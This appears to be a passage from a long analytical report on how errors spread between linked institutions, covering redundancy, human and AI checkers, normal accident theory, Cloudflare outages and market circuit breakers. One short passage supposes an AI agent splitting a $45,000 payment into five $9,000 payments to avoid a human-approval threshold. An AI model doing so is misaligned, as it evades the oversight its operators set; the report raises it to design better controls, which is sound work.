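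Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, when people take greater risks because they feel protected. Two rubber O-rings sealed the joint that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The night before the launch, managers at the company that made the booster rockets at first supported a delay because of the cold. They changed their minds after an official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold stiffened both rings.

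The strength of these effects is mostly unknown. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's chance. Two guards together then stop 84% of attacks, three stop 83%, and six stop none. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows that the result depends heavily on that assumption. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's chance by 0.85, the group's effectiveness climbs to about 92% with five guards and then falls slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100%. Bunn notes that no public data could settle which assumption is right, and suggests measuring the effect in exercises with mock attackers.

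Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that an earlier article in the same journal overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions. Of the three hypotheses, shared failure has the best evidence, because engineers can count the cases.

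### People as checkers of automated decisions

A person seems a natural choice for an independent check on a program. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three AI models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Kohli also calculated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators, at least about twice the models' figure. That comparison overstates people's independence because it counted the majority's answer as correct, so a mistake that most people shared could not show up.

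A reviewer who sees a program's answer before forming an opinion is no longer independent of it. In a study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were about 80% and 20%. In Michigan, staff who reviewed fraud findings were not independent either, because the procedure had them follow the same logic trees as the computer.

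Human review also fails as a check when reviewers have too little time to find reasons to disagree. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, after software flagged a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment, and had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if each case had taken five minutes. Cigna disputed the report and said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine claims. Even so, a doctor cannot read a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' approval provided little independent check on the software.

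Another measure of human review is how often reviewers overrule the program. In Poland, a program sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get, and employment office staff could change the result. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015), in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, reported that staff did so in fewer than one case in 100.

A low override rate might mean that the program is nearly always right, or that reviewers are missing its errors. Telling which requires an independent estimate of how often the program is wrong. If it is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers change 1% of its decisions, they have caught at most a tenth of its mistakes. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because reviewers may be overruling correct decisions. The Michigan agency learned how much its investigators had missed only when it reopened their cases.

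### When AI checkers could keep up

The best counterargument is that AI checkers are cheap and fast enough to check every exchange. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), one small model working alone matched a more complex setup in 46 seconds.

In the earlier example, five institutions that exchanged reports ten times a day had to correct 40% of errors per exchange to stop them from growing, but people corrected only about 7%. If an AI checker caught 90% of errors at every exchange, the copying formula would give a growth factor of 1 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.5, so a rare error would shrink to about a thousandth of its original level in a day.

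That calculation assumes that the checker's misses are random, so it will probably catch at the next exchange what it missed at this one. But a checker that always catches nine kinds of error and never catches a tenth would also score 90% on a test in which all ten kinds were equally common. The tenth kind would then spread as if there were no checker, however often the checks ran.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models each error as having its own chance of getting past the checker, so running the same model again, or others with the same blind spots, soon stops helping. A checker can be excellent on random errors and poor on the mistakes a system really makes, so the remedy is to test it on real mistakes from the system it will check. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) adds that the checker needs retesting whenever that system changes, partly because stronger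 models get more wrong answers past a fixed set of tests.

A checker also needs evidence to check a claim against. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), AI judges that could see the source document had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.775, while those without it reached at most 0.587 (guessing scores 0.5). The reviewer agents that failed to stop a planted claim in the framework experiments also lacked a source document. Someone checking a warehouse valuation might use the deed, recent sales or a surveyor's photographs.

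Checkers also need to make different errors, and institutions have to measure whether they do. In the fact-checking study, a judge from another model family made errors no less similar to the original judge's than a judge from the same family did. Pairing models that disagreed did help. The second stage improved accuracy by 10.0 points where the two models were least alike and by 3.0 points where they were most alike, though this result comes from only six arrangements. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found that errors were not distinguishably more alike between models from the same family than between other pairs.

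Finally, people or software must act on the checker's warnings. If 1% of figures are wrong and the checker catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the correct ones, about 85% of its warnings are false. If people must investigate every warning, the review desk is overloaded again. If software rejects flagged figures automatically, the checker becomes one more automated system whose mistakes other institutions act on.

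Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share. This is a good use of scarce human time, since 100 known errors are enough to estimate a 90% catch rate to within about six percentage points. But a sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing no example of a type that makes up 1% of all errors. If the checker cannot detect that type, the test may well not reveal it.

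## How well does normal accident theory explain failures of metrics?

Normal accident theory explains how a wrong number spreads better than it explains why the number was wrong. In a pure system accident, as Perrow describes it, no designer, manager or operator did anything seriously wrong, but many proxy errors begin with somebody who gains from them. Critics have also criticized the theory's treatment of reactors and refineries, and some of the flaws they found matter more when the failing part is a number.

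### Vague terms and few accidents

In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow's concepts are ill-defined and apply to only a very small category of accidents, and that the theory has little relevance to policy.

Perrow says normal accidents are vastly rarer than component failure accidents, and few documented metric failures qualify as normal accidents. Michigan's false fraud findings came from flawed rules and reached the tax authorities along routes the agency had set up, so by Perrow's test they were a large component failure accident. The AWS outage fits the theory much better, but it mostly involved missing numbers rather than wrong ones.

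The complaint about definitions is more serious. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) notes that Perrow lists many features of complex systems but never defines coupling. He also puts whole industries in one place on his chart, although designs within an industry differ. The paper quotes a footnote in which he concedes that he may have partly inferred the two properties from a rough idea of how often each system has accidents. If air traffic control has few accidents, a believer in the theory may decide that it must be loosely coupled and then look for evidence, in which case the theory would fit any accident record.

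Nobody has recorded a full-scale cascade of metric failures among institutions that exchange numbers, so a writer who fears one can call the institutions tightly coupled and no data can disprove the label. The label is also too coarse to classify whole industries. A bank might approve a car loan within seconds based on a credit score, but spend six weeks and several visits on a factory loan. Only the first decision is tightly coupled to the score, so it makes more sense to classify each link than banking as a whole.

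Leveson and colleagues add that the chart predicts accident rates badly. Perrow puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rates as much less complex, has historically been very dangerous. Part of this criticism fails, because Perrow attributes most mining accidents to component failures, which his theory is not meant to predict. But this defence makes the theory hard to refute. Anyone who counts system accidents has to decide which accidents nobody could have anticipated, and hindsight affects that decision.

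Some accidents only look unforeseeable because nobody examined the system carefully enough. Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), a blog post on Hopkins's study of the 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, describes hazard and operability analysis, in which engineers try to imagine everything that might go wrong in a plant and find a way to prevent each problem. The company had done this for some risks at Longford but not all. An agency could do something similar with a metric by inventing a claimant with an ordinary work history and following her record through every institution that would receive it. One such test could have exposed Michigan's averaging rule.

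### When every part works

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. Leveson and colleagues say that Perrow and his opponents both confuse the two. They give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. The software interpreted the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software had both worked correctly.

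The lander's software was acting on a proxy for touching the ground, so this objection applies directly to metrics. A valuation service can be reliable in the engineers' sense, always available and always giving the same figure for the same warehouse, while overstating the value of every warehouse in the city. A bank that monitored the service only for faults would not detect the overvaluation.

Perrow's definition of an accident is also a problem, because it requires damage to more than one unit of the system and a disruption of its output. Leveson and colleagues point out that an event that killed hundreds of people but left the system undamaged would not count. MiDAS kept issuing findings for 22 months while penalty income rose, and the harm fell on claimants. Metric cascades may often look like this, because the institutions continue to lend, pay and rank while their decisions get worse.

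Leveson's alternative, an accident model called STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. Every controller, whether a person or a program, needs a model of what it controls, and accidents often happen when that model no longer matches reality. For example, a health minister has received no reports of water quality problems in a town, so he believes the water is better than it is and makes decisions on that basis. This is effectively a proxy error, and it can happen without any component failing. STAMP is also practical for engineers, who can ask what each decision-maker believes and what feedback would correct a false belief.

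STAMP is harder to apply between institutions than within one. It arranges a system in levels, with each level imposing constraints on the one below and receiving reports from it. A hospital, an insurer and an employer who pays premiums are not levels of one hierarchy, and a government that regulates all three may never see the numbers that pass between them.

### Organizations with long safe records

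Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied what they called high-reliability organizations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. They credited technical expertise, a high priority on safety, attention to small problems, and letting front-line workers make decisions in a crisis. If these organizations are also complex and tightly coupled, good management can prevent accidents that Perrow considers inevitable.

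Perrow cites Scott Sagan, who tested normal accident theory and high-reliability theory against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system and found high-reliability theory inadequate. Leveson and colleagues think that both sides misclassified the organizations. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, and aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert flights. The organizations also understood their technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. The researchers chose them for their good records, and organizations that fail might have the same practices. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, observes that the arguments between the two schools have changed remarkably little, which suggests that the issues are still unresolved.

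Institutions that exchange numbers lack some of the conditions that made aircraft carriers safe. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing without knowing what is happening elsewhere, because aborting is almost always safe. A clerk in a benefits office rarely has a safe option like this. If she holds back a doubtful payment, a family may miss its rent, and if she approves it, the agency may pay a false claim. Leveson and colleagues describe a similar problem at busy airports, where pilots who abandoned a landing came too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

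Min and Borch (2021), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, applied normal accident theory and high-reliability theory to automated markets, using documents, 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at a trading firm. They argue that tight coupling and complex interactions make these markets prone to large accidents, and they draw on high-reliability research for ways to manage the risk. In the 2010 flash crash, however, firms that prudently stopped trading made prices worse for everyone else, so it may not be enough for each firm to become more careful.

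### Wolf's test on refineries

Very few researchers have tested Perrow's theory statistically. Frederick Wolf's *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) is the main attempt. According to Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005), Wolf modelled a refinery as process units, the pipes that link them, and the points where pipes connect or where operators monitor and control the flow. He combined counts of these with knowledge of the refining process to create an index of complexity, which represents the largest number of states the refinery could be in. For example, ten control points that can each be low, normal or high have 59,049 possible combinations, and an eleventh triples that.

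Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions. In a later paper, *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases (*p* = 0.01, meaning that if no relationship existed, one at least this strong would appear in about 1 in 100 samples). He suggests that managers' budget decisions, as well as the manufacturing process, may cause tight coupling. That fits the way institutions cut slack to save money.

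These results support Perrow, but less directly than the title of the second paper implies. Most releases and fires are probably component failures, and a more complex refinery is likely to have more parts that can leak. If each valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking each year, a refinery with 2,000 valves will average two leaks a year and one with 6,000 will average six, even if no failure interacts with another. The support would be stronger if more complex refineries had more accidents than simpler ones with similar numbers of parts, or if the extra accidents were shown to involve several failures in combination.

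Sammarco tried to measure software complexity by drawing a computer system as a network of variables and testing 15 measures of its structure, such as the number of independent paths through it and the number of variables that depend on a single one. Then 32 people each used a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated system for controlling lights. They found the complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use, and five of the 15 measures correlated with their ratings. The study tested users' perceptions, not whether complexity leads to accidents. The measures could also apply to institutions, for example by counting the lenders that use one credit bureau. But this would require a complete map of the links, and in an interactively complex system some of the links are hidden.

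### Accident or gaming?

The financial crisis of 2008 divided people who accept most of Perrow's theory. *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, treats the crisis as a systems accident, in which small failures interact. It uses this view to explain how defaults on risky "subprime" mortgages could destroy banks on two continents, even though these mortgages were a small part of the American mortgage market, which was itself a small part of the world's credit.

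Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, apply the theory in detail. They argue that the financial sector had become so complex and tightly coupled that, under the unusual conditions of the time, one component failure, an unusually high number of mortgage defaults, could bring down much of it. Guillén and Suárez (2010), in *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009*, also call the crisis a normal accident, but they attribute the complexity and tight coupling in the United States to political, regulatory and organizational decisions made during the 1990s.

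Perrow rejected this use of his theory. In *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), he agreed that the complexity and coupling were evident, but argued that the cause was the behaviour of key people who knew they were imposing great risks on their firms, their clients and society. In a talk the same year, *Markets, Information, and the Spreading of Risks* (2010), he pointed to regulators, elected representatives and the many warnings, and called structural and cultural explanations "valuable but incomplete".

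The two sides partly answer different questions. Perrow addresses why so many people took such risks, and the other side explains why the losses spread so far. The same links between banks would have passed on the losses even if lenders had honestly misjudged house prices, and with looser links, reckless lenders might have ruined themselves and few others. Perrow's answer matters for prevention, however, because explaining the system to people who already know about a risk and profit from it will not stop them.

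Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, extend his argument to AI. They reject the idea that disasters are freak accidents, because closer examination shows that people knew about the hazards and failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. In their account of the 2008 financial crisis, new financial technology gave people an incentive and a means to under-rate and hide risk. A risk rating is a proxy, so people profited from a proxy error. They draw their lessons from famous disasters, though, and investigators can often find a warning after the event. They also describe a proxy error that nobody intended. A healthcare model used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how sick they were, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the American system spends less for equivalent conditions. Its developers had been explicitly concerned about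 bias and still missed the error.

Perrow's encyclopedia article describes a case that combines deliberate choice with unplanned interaction. A large reinsurance company, which insures other insurers, collected premiums in many countries and found that it earned more by moving the money between currencies than from insurance. It hired more traders and cut its property inspectors. The remaining inspectors had no time to rate risks properly, and the company encouraged them to sign up overly risky properties to bring in more premiums. Fires and explosions increased, but the trading gains more than covered the company's losses, and the public bore the rest of the cost. Nobody wanted fires or planned a connection between currency markets and factory safety, but the company deliberately let its risk ratings become less reliable, even though they were the proxy it should have used to detect the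 danger.

### What changes when an error pays

If some institutions profit from a proxy error, parts of Perrow's theory need revision. He expects system accidents to be rare because several failures have to occur together. Suppose an accident needs four failures at once, as at Three Mile Island. If the failures are independent and each is present on 5% of days, all four will coincide about once in 160,000 days, or more than 400 years. But if each failure saves somebody money and is therefore present on half of all days, all four will coincide about one day in 16, though nobody planned the combination. Perrow makes a related point, that production pressure greatly increases the opportunities for small failures to interact.

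A single institution that profits from an error can also keep it in circulation while the others correct it. In the earlier example of five institutions that read one another's reports once a day, a rare error died out. If one of the five never corrects the error because it profits from it, the growth factor rises from 0.9 to about 1.12, and the error spreads. Once that institution holds the error permanently, the copying formula gives each of the other four about a 25% chance of holding it on any day, even though they correct as carefully as before. They could get rid of the error if they stopped reading the fifth institution's reports, but they would have to know which institution that was.

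Checks are weaker against people who look for gaps in them. Suppose that a bank's software misses 10% of inflated valuations at random. An honest mistake goes through the software once, so it has a 10% chance of passing. A borrower who submits ten inflated valuations from different appraisers, one after another, has a 65% chance that at least one will pass. He can then return to the appraiser whose valuation passed.

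An error can also spread more slowly when someone profits from it, if the institution reading the number knows that the one supplying it benefits. Insurers discount hospitals' codes for that reason. An error that benefits both sides is worse. For example, a lender may earn a fee for each mortgage, while the bank that buys the mortgage resells it before anyone defaults. Neither has a reason to check, and the loss falls on someone further along. Perrow's two conditions do not identify places where both sides benefit, so an assessment of a network has to record who gains from an error as well as how fast it spreads.

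### Slow decline

A metric can also lose its meaning without a sudden failure or deliberate fraud. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one such process the normalization of deviance, based on her study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen and documented erosion in the shuttle's O-ring seals on earlier flights. After each safe return, the erosion seemed more acceptable, until engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe. The managers who approved the last flight sincerely believed that it was safe, whereas people who game a metric know that the number is wrong. Normalization also does not require a surprising combination of failures, because the trouble builds up through years of similar decisions.

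Suppose a valuation service overstates the value of warehouses by 2% more each year, too little for a bank to notice. The bank lends 80% of each valuation, so at first it has a large margin. By the twelfth year, the valuations are about 27% too high and a new loan is slightly larger than the warehouse's true value. If borrowers keep paying, each year of repayments seems to confirm the valuations. Perrow's theory explains little about these twelve years, since no component has failed and nothing has been disrupted. It becomes relevant when a few borrowers default and the bank discovers that it has no margin, because the outcome then depends on how quickly the bank's losses reach others.

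Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, a September 2026 paper, apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They identify four mechanisms:

- production pressure, which makes people treat safety work as an obstacle;
- false assurance from prior success, when people take the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety;
- structural secrecy, when the division of work keeps safety information from those who could act on it;
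- erosion of independent oversight, as regulators come to rely on the firms they regulate.

Their example of the last mechanism, the Boeing 737 MAX, is also a metric failure. A program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Faulty readings from the sensor led to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had increased the program's authority in steps and judged each step acceptable. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), relied on Boeing employees to do much of the safety analysis on its behalf. FAA managers also overruled their own engineers who had raised concerns. Perrow would probably not call this a system accident, given those warnings.

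Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms are now present in AI development. Companies take good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and they write and enforce the policies that are supposed to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their argument rests on analogy. They chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also concede that revisions to companies' safety policies are consistent with learning as well as drift.

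They propose a partial way to tell whether companies are learning or deviance is becoming normal. If companies are learning, they should revise their policies after new safety information appears, but if deviance is becoming normal, they should revise them after competitors move. The same comparison would work for other metrics. Researchers could look at whether a ministry changes its definition of a hospital waiting time after an audit finds errors, or in the months before it has to publish results against a target.

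Vaughan's idea describes slow decline better than Perrow's does, but it fits metric failures imperfectly. The shuttle engineers could inspect a seal and measure the erosion. If a school's test results rise while its pupils learn less, people at the school may see no comparable sign unless somebody tests the pupils in another way, so they may have no deviance to get used to.

### What a test on linked institutions would have to measure

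To avoid the circularity that Perrow admitted, researchers would need to measure both conditions before looking at failures. For complexity, they could ask each institution's staff to list everyone who uses its figures, then check the list against records of data transfers. The share of recorded users missing from the list would be the measure of hidden links. For coupling, they could compare the time an institution usually takes to correct a figure with the time between a figure's arrival and the first decision that is hard to reverse.

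Researchers would also need errors whose correct values are known. Michigan's review is a possible source, since it identified tens of thousands of findings that the agency later reversed. Researchers could trace these into credit files, background checks and tax records. They should include errors that did not spread, because Perrow complains that investigators who blame an accident on conditions A and B do not examine the plants that had both conditions but no accident.

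Normal accident theory predicts that interactive complexity and tight coupling together cause more failures than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 wrong figures cause a wrong decision at a third institution when exchange is slow and all links are known, and that this number rises to 20 with hidden links alone and to 30 with fast exchange alone. If the two effects add, the combination should give 40. Perrow's theory implies a clearly higher number, such as 60. Researchers would need about 2,300 wrong figures in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

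Finally, they would have to record who gains from each error and in which direction. Honest mistakes in a metric should be corrected equally quickly whether they make an institution look better or worse. If institutions fix unflattering errors in a week and leave flattering ones for a year, their incentives explain part of the spread, and researchers who measured only complexity and coupling would wrongly attribute all of it to those two conditions.

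## What can loosen coupling, and at what cost?

In the copying formula, whether a rare error grows depends on how often institutions exchange figures, how likely they are to copy an error each time, how the links between them are arranged, and how many errors they correct between exchanges. A remedy has to change at least one of these. In the earlier example, five institutions read one another's reports ten times a day, and errors grew. This table shows how far each quantity would have to move to stop the growth if nothing else changed.

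| What the remedy changes | In the example | Needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges per day | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of copying an error from one source, per exchange | 10% | under 1.7% |
| Links, measured by *r* | 4 | 0 (no loops at all) |
| Errors corrected per exchange | 6.7% | over 40% |

Cutting links is the hardest option because *r* cannot lie between 0 and 1, and at ten exchanges a day even a single loop lets an error persist. Smaller changes can work in combination. If the institutions exchanged reports twice a day and were half as likely to copy an error, a rare error would shrink by about 9% per exchange with every link still in place.

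### Releasing changes in stages

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and carries roughly a fifth of the world's web traffic, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026). One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and website owners can block visitors based on the score. The model reads a file listing the traits to consider. Bot operators change their tactics quickly, so a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network.

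Cloudflare (2025) traces its failure of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions. After the change, a query that had always returned one list of traits also returned duplicates from another part of the database. The resulting file grew past 200 entries, the most the software could hold, although the model normally used only about 60. The software crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

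Engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, which made the fault harder to find. At first only part of the database produced bad files, so the network received a good or a bad file every five minutes and kept recovering and failing. The team suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which ran on separate systems, happened to go down too. Errors began at about 11:20 UTC. The team was not confident that the file was to blame until 13:37, and most traffic flowed normally again at 14:30, after engineers had sent out an older version. Changing the database gradually gave no protection because each file it produced still went to the whole network at once.

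Everyone could see the crash because the output was missing. But some customers were still on an older version of the software, which kept running and gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked bots would then have turned away large numbers of real people, though Cloudflare does not give a count. This part of the failure was a small cascading metric failure, because one company's wrong number caused other companies' rules to produce wrong decisions.

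Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees' traffic, then to customers on free plans, and then to a growing share of everyone else. It automatically reversed a release if something went wrong. Configuration files skipped this process and reached 90% of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published that December, set out a plan called "Fail Small" to put configuration through the same stages.

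The company had a second outage before the plan was ready. On 5 December, engineers were gradually releasing protection against a newly discovered vulnerability when they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the change. They turned the tool off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. The switch took effect on every server within seconds and triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Cloudflare (2025), this affected customers accounting for 28% of its traffic for about 25 minutes. The kill switch was meant to correct problems, but it was itself tightly coupled. Fast propagation also helped the recovery, because the engineers' reversal reached the network in only about a minute.

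The clearest evidence that slower spread limits harm comes from a failure in the Fail Small work itself. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automatic task for removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The task asked a database for the blocks awaiting deletion but left one value blank, and the database returned all 4,306 blocks instead. The task withdrew about 1,100 of them, one after another, before an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. At that pace, withdrawing them all would have taken more than three hours. If the change had applied everywhere at once, as in November, all the blocks would have been withdrawn before anyone could step in. But no automatic check had stopped the task, and restoring the last blocks took more than four hours.

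Cloudflare had finished the work by spring 2026. Its completion report, *Code Orange*, describes a tool that bundles configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverses them if the network's health worsens. The company says that a bad file like November's would now reach only a small percentage of traffic, but later events have hardly tested that claim. Tech Times reports two faults from one weekend in June 2026. One was a hardware failure in a single data centre, which staged releases could not have prevented. The other was a configuration error in some of the certificates that browsers use to verify websites. It affected only some sites, but engineers took about ten hours to fix it, and the same kind of error had occurred earlier that week.

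The work took over half a year and had priority over the engineers' other work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* had warned in December that staging all global configuration could take months, and Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) observes that a company stays exposed to a known risk while it builds the fix. Staging also permanently slows releases. If a release has four stages of 15 minutes each, a new way of detecting bots takes an hour to reach everyone, and bots can exploit the delay.

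Staged releases also depend on faults showing up quickly. Counting error pages would have caught November's crash, but Cloudflare would also have had to monitor the scores to catch the zeros, which produced no errors. A wrong warehouse valuation is even harder to catch, because the loan it supports may take years to go bad, and no lender will keep a release at its first stage for that long.

### Pauses and the pull of a threshold

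Staging slows every exchange, while a pause stops exchanges only when some measure crosses a threshold. The five-second pause that ended the 2010 flash crash suggests that this can work, but pauses worked badly in China in 2016.

After a crash in 2015, Chinese regulators introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading automatically, on 1 January 2016. If the CSI 300 share index moved 5% from its previous close, the whole market stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, trading ended for the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that on 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit the 5% limit at 1:12 pm and the 7% limit at 1:33 pm, six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit them at 9:42 and 9:58 am, with only about a minute of trading between the halts. Regulators suspended the rule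 from 8 January.

Researchers call the suspected cause the magnet effect. Investors who expect a halt hurry to sell while they still can, which pushes the price towards the threshold and makes the halt more likely. According to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator blamed this effect but also said that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump.

Jian and colleagues looked for the effect in second-by-second futures prices. As the index approached a trigger level, they found no increase in volatility or in the ordinary chance of a fall, but sudden price jumps became more likely. They found no such pattern in a period without the breaker when the index moved far enough to have triggered one. The evidence covers only four trading days, so it is hard to say how general the result is. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) present a theoretical model in *The Dark Side of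 Circuit Breakers* in which volatility does rise sharply near the trigger level, and they report data that support it. They also conclude that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall.

American evidence points the other way. In March 2020, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index halted trading for 15 minutes on each of four days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. WFE, the stock exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before a halt, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. Exchanges and trading firms wrote the MWCB report and have an interest in the rules they run, but their conclusion fits what happened, since none of the four falls reached the next threshold for a halt that day.

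The spacing of the thresholds may explain much of the difference. After China's first halt, a further fall of two percentage points closed the market for the day, whereas the next American threshold was six points lower, at 13%. An investor in Shanghai therefore had much more reason to sell immediately. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) said the Chinese thresholds were too low and too close together. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes basing halts on how volatile prices are instead of how far they have fallen, and finds that this weakens the pull.

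Pauses also suit some price moves better than others. If a mistaken order or a faulty program moved the price, 15 minutes may be enough to find the error. If bad news moved the price, the halt only delays sales that people have good reason to make. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the Chinese halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information without stabilizing the market.

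AI agents that need a person's approval for payments above a fixed amount could face a similar incentive. Suppose the threshold is $10,000 and an agent has to pay a $45,000 bill quickly. It could make five payments of $9,000, and nobody would review them. The agent could do this without intending to avoid review, because smaller payments would go through sooner. Requiring approval based on the total paid to one recipient in a day would be harder to get around, but it would also send more harmless payments to the reviewers.

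### Refusing a number, and cutting links

An institution can also reduce the risk of copying an error by checking each number before using it, but it then has to decide what to do when one fails. Cloudflare's software now keeps the last good configuration if there is one, which the company calls "fail stale". Otherwise it either lets traffic through with reduced functions ("fail open") or blocks it ("fail close"), depending on which does less harm.

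A bank that receives an implausible valuation could use last month's figure, lend without one, or refuse the loan. Last month's figure may be out of date, and the longer the bank relies on it, the larger the proxy error may become. Lending without a figure invites fraud. Refusing the loan is safe for the bank, but it penalizes a customer who has done nothing wrong.

Refusing records that fail a security check can make working websites unreachable, as happened with Germany's .de addresses on 5 May 2026. The registry for these addresses made a mistake while replacing the cryptographic keys that prove its records are genuine. According to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare reveals what's behind major internet outages* (2026), the servers that check these proofs then rejected every .de address for several hours, so people who depended on those servers could not reach the websites. Servers that did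 not check would have kept working, but they would also have accepted a forged record.

Removing dependencies between systems protects against errors that checks miss. In November, customers who wanted to change their settings to get around the Cloudflare outage often could not log in, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had also failed. The company has since removed such dependencies and begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. An error in the copy for free customers cannot directly reach the other groups. The separate copies cost more to run, and free customers bear more of the risk because they receive each change first.

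Websites could also cut their dependence on Cloudflare by paying for a second provider. Setting one up in advance seems much safer than doing so during an outage. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for companies that worked around the November failure, such as who approved the emergency changes, whether staff moved work to personal devices, and whether anyone planned to undo the workarounds afterwards. Perrow hopes people can improvise substitutes in a loosely coupled system, but each improvised route is also a new link, and it adds to interactive complexity if nobody records it.

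### Who pays for spare capacity

Correcting errors faster requires people with time and access. Cloudflare's engineers lost time in both 2025 outages because the company's security controls kept them out of the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 important services, and in April 2026 it practised using it with more than 200 staff. The time spent on such a drill is slack, and Cloudflare has good reason to spend it, because its own customers are harmed by outages and can leave.

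An institution has much less reason to pay when the benefit goes to others. Suppose ten banks rely on one another's figures, and a checking desk costs a bank $1 million a year. Each desk catches errors that would otherwise cost each of the ten banks $300,000 a year. A bank with the only desk pays $1 million to save itself $300,000, while the other nine each save $300,000 without paying. If all ten have desks, each pays $1 million and saves $3 million, but any one bank could gain $700,000 a year by closing its desk, as long as the others kept theirs.

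This is the case for a common rule. If every bank must keep a desk, no bank puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals by doing so, and all ten gain $2 million a year. A bank outside the rule, perhaps in another country, would still benefit without paying for a desk, so the rule has to cover most of those who exchange figures.

However, a required reserve is a proxy, as in the example of the bank with overvalued warehouses, and institutions can improve the number without adding any slack. Suppose a rule requires reviewers to have at least 20% of their time free. A reviewer who handles 14 cases in an eight-hour day, at half an hour each, has one hour free, or 12.5%. If the office lowers its official time per case to 24 minutes, the same cases take 5.6 hours on paper, leaving 30% of her day free. The office then meets the rule, although she has no more free time than before.

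A regulator could instead test whether the reserve works by submitting known errors and timing how long the office takes to correct them. This is harder to fake, though staff who learn to recognize the test cases can rush them through. It also costs more, and the errors would have to stay out of real people's records.

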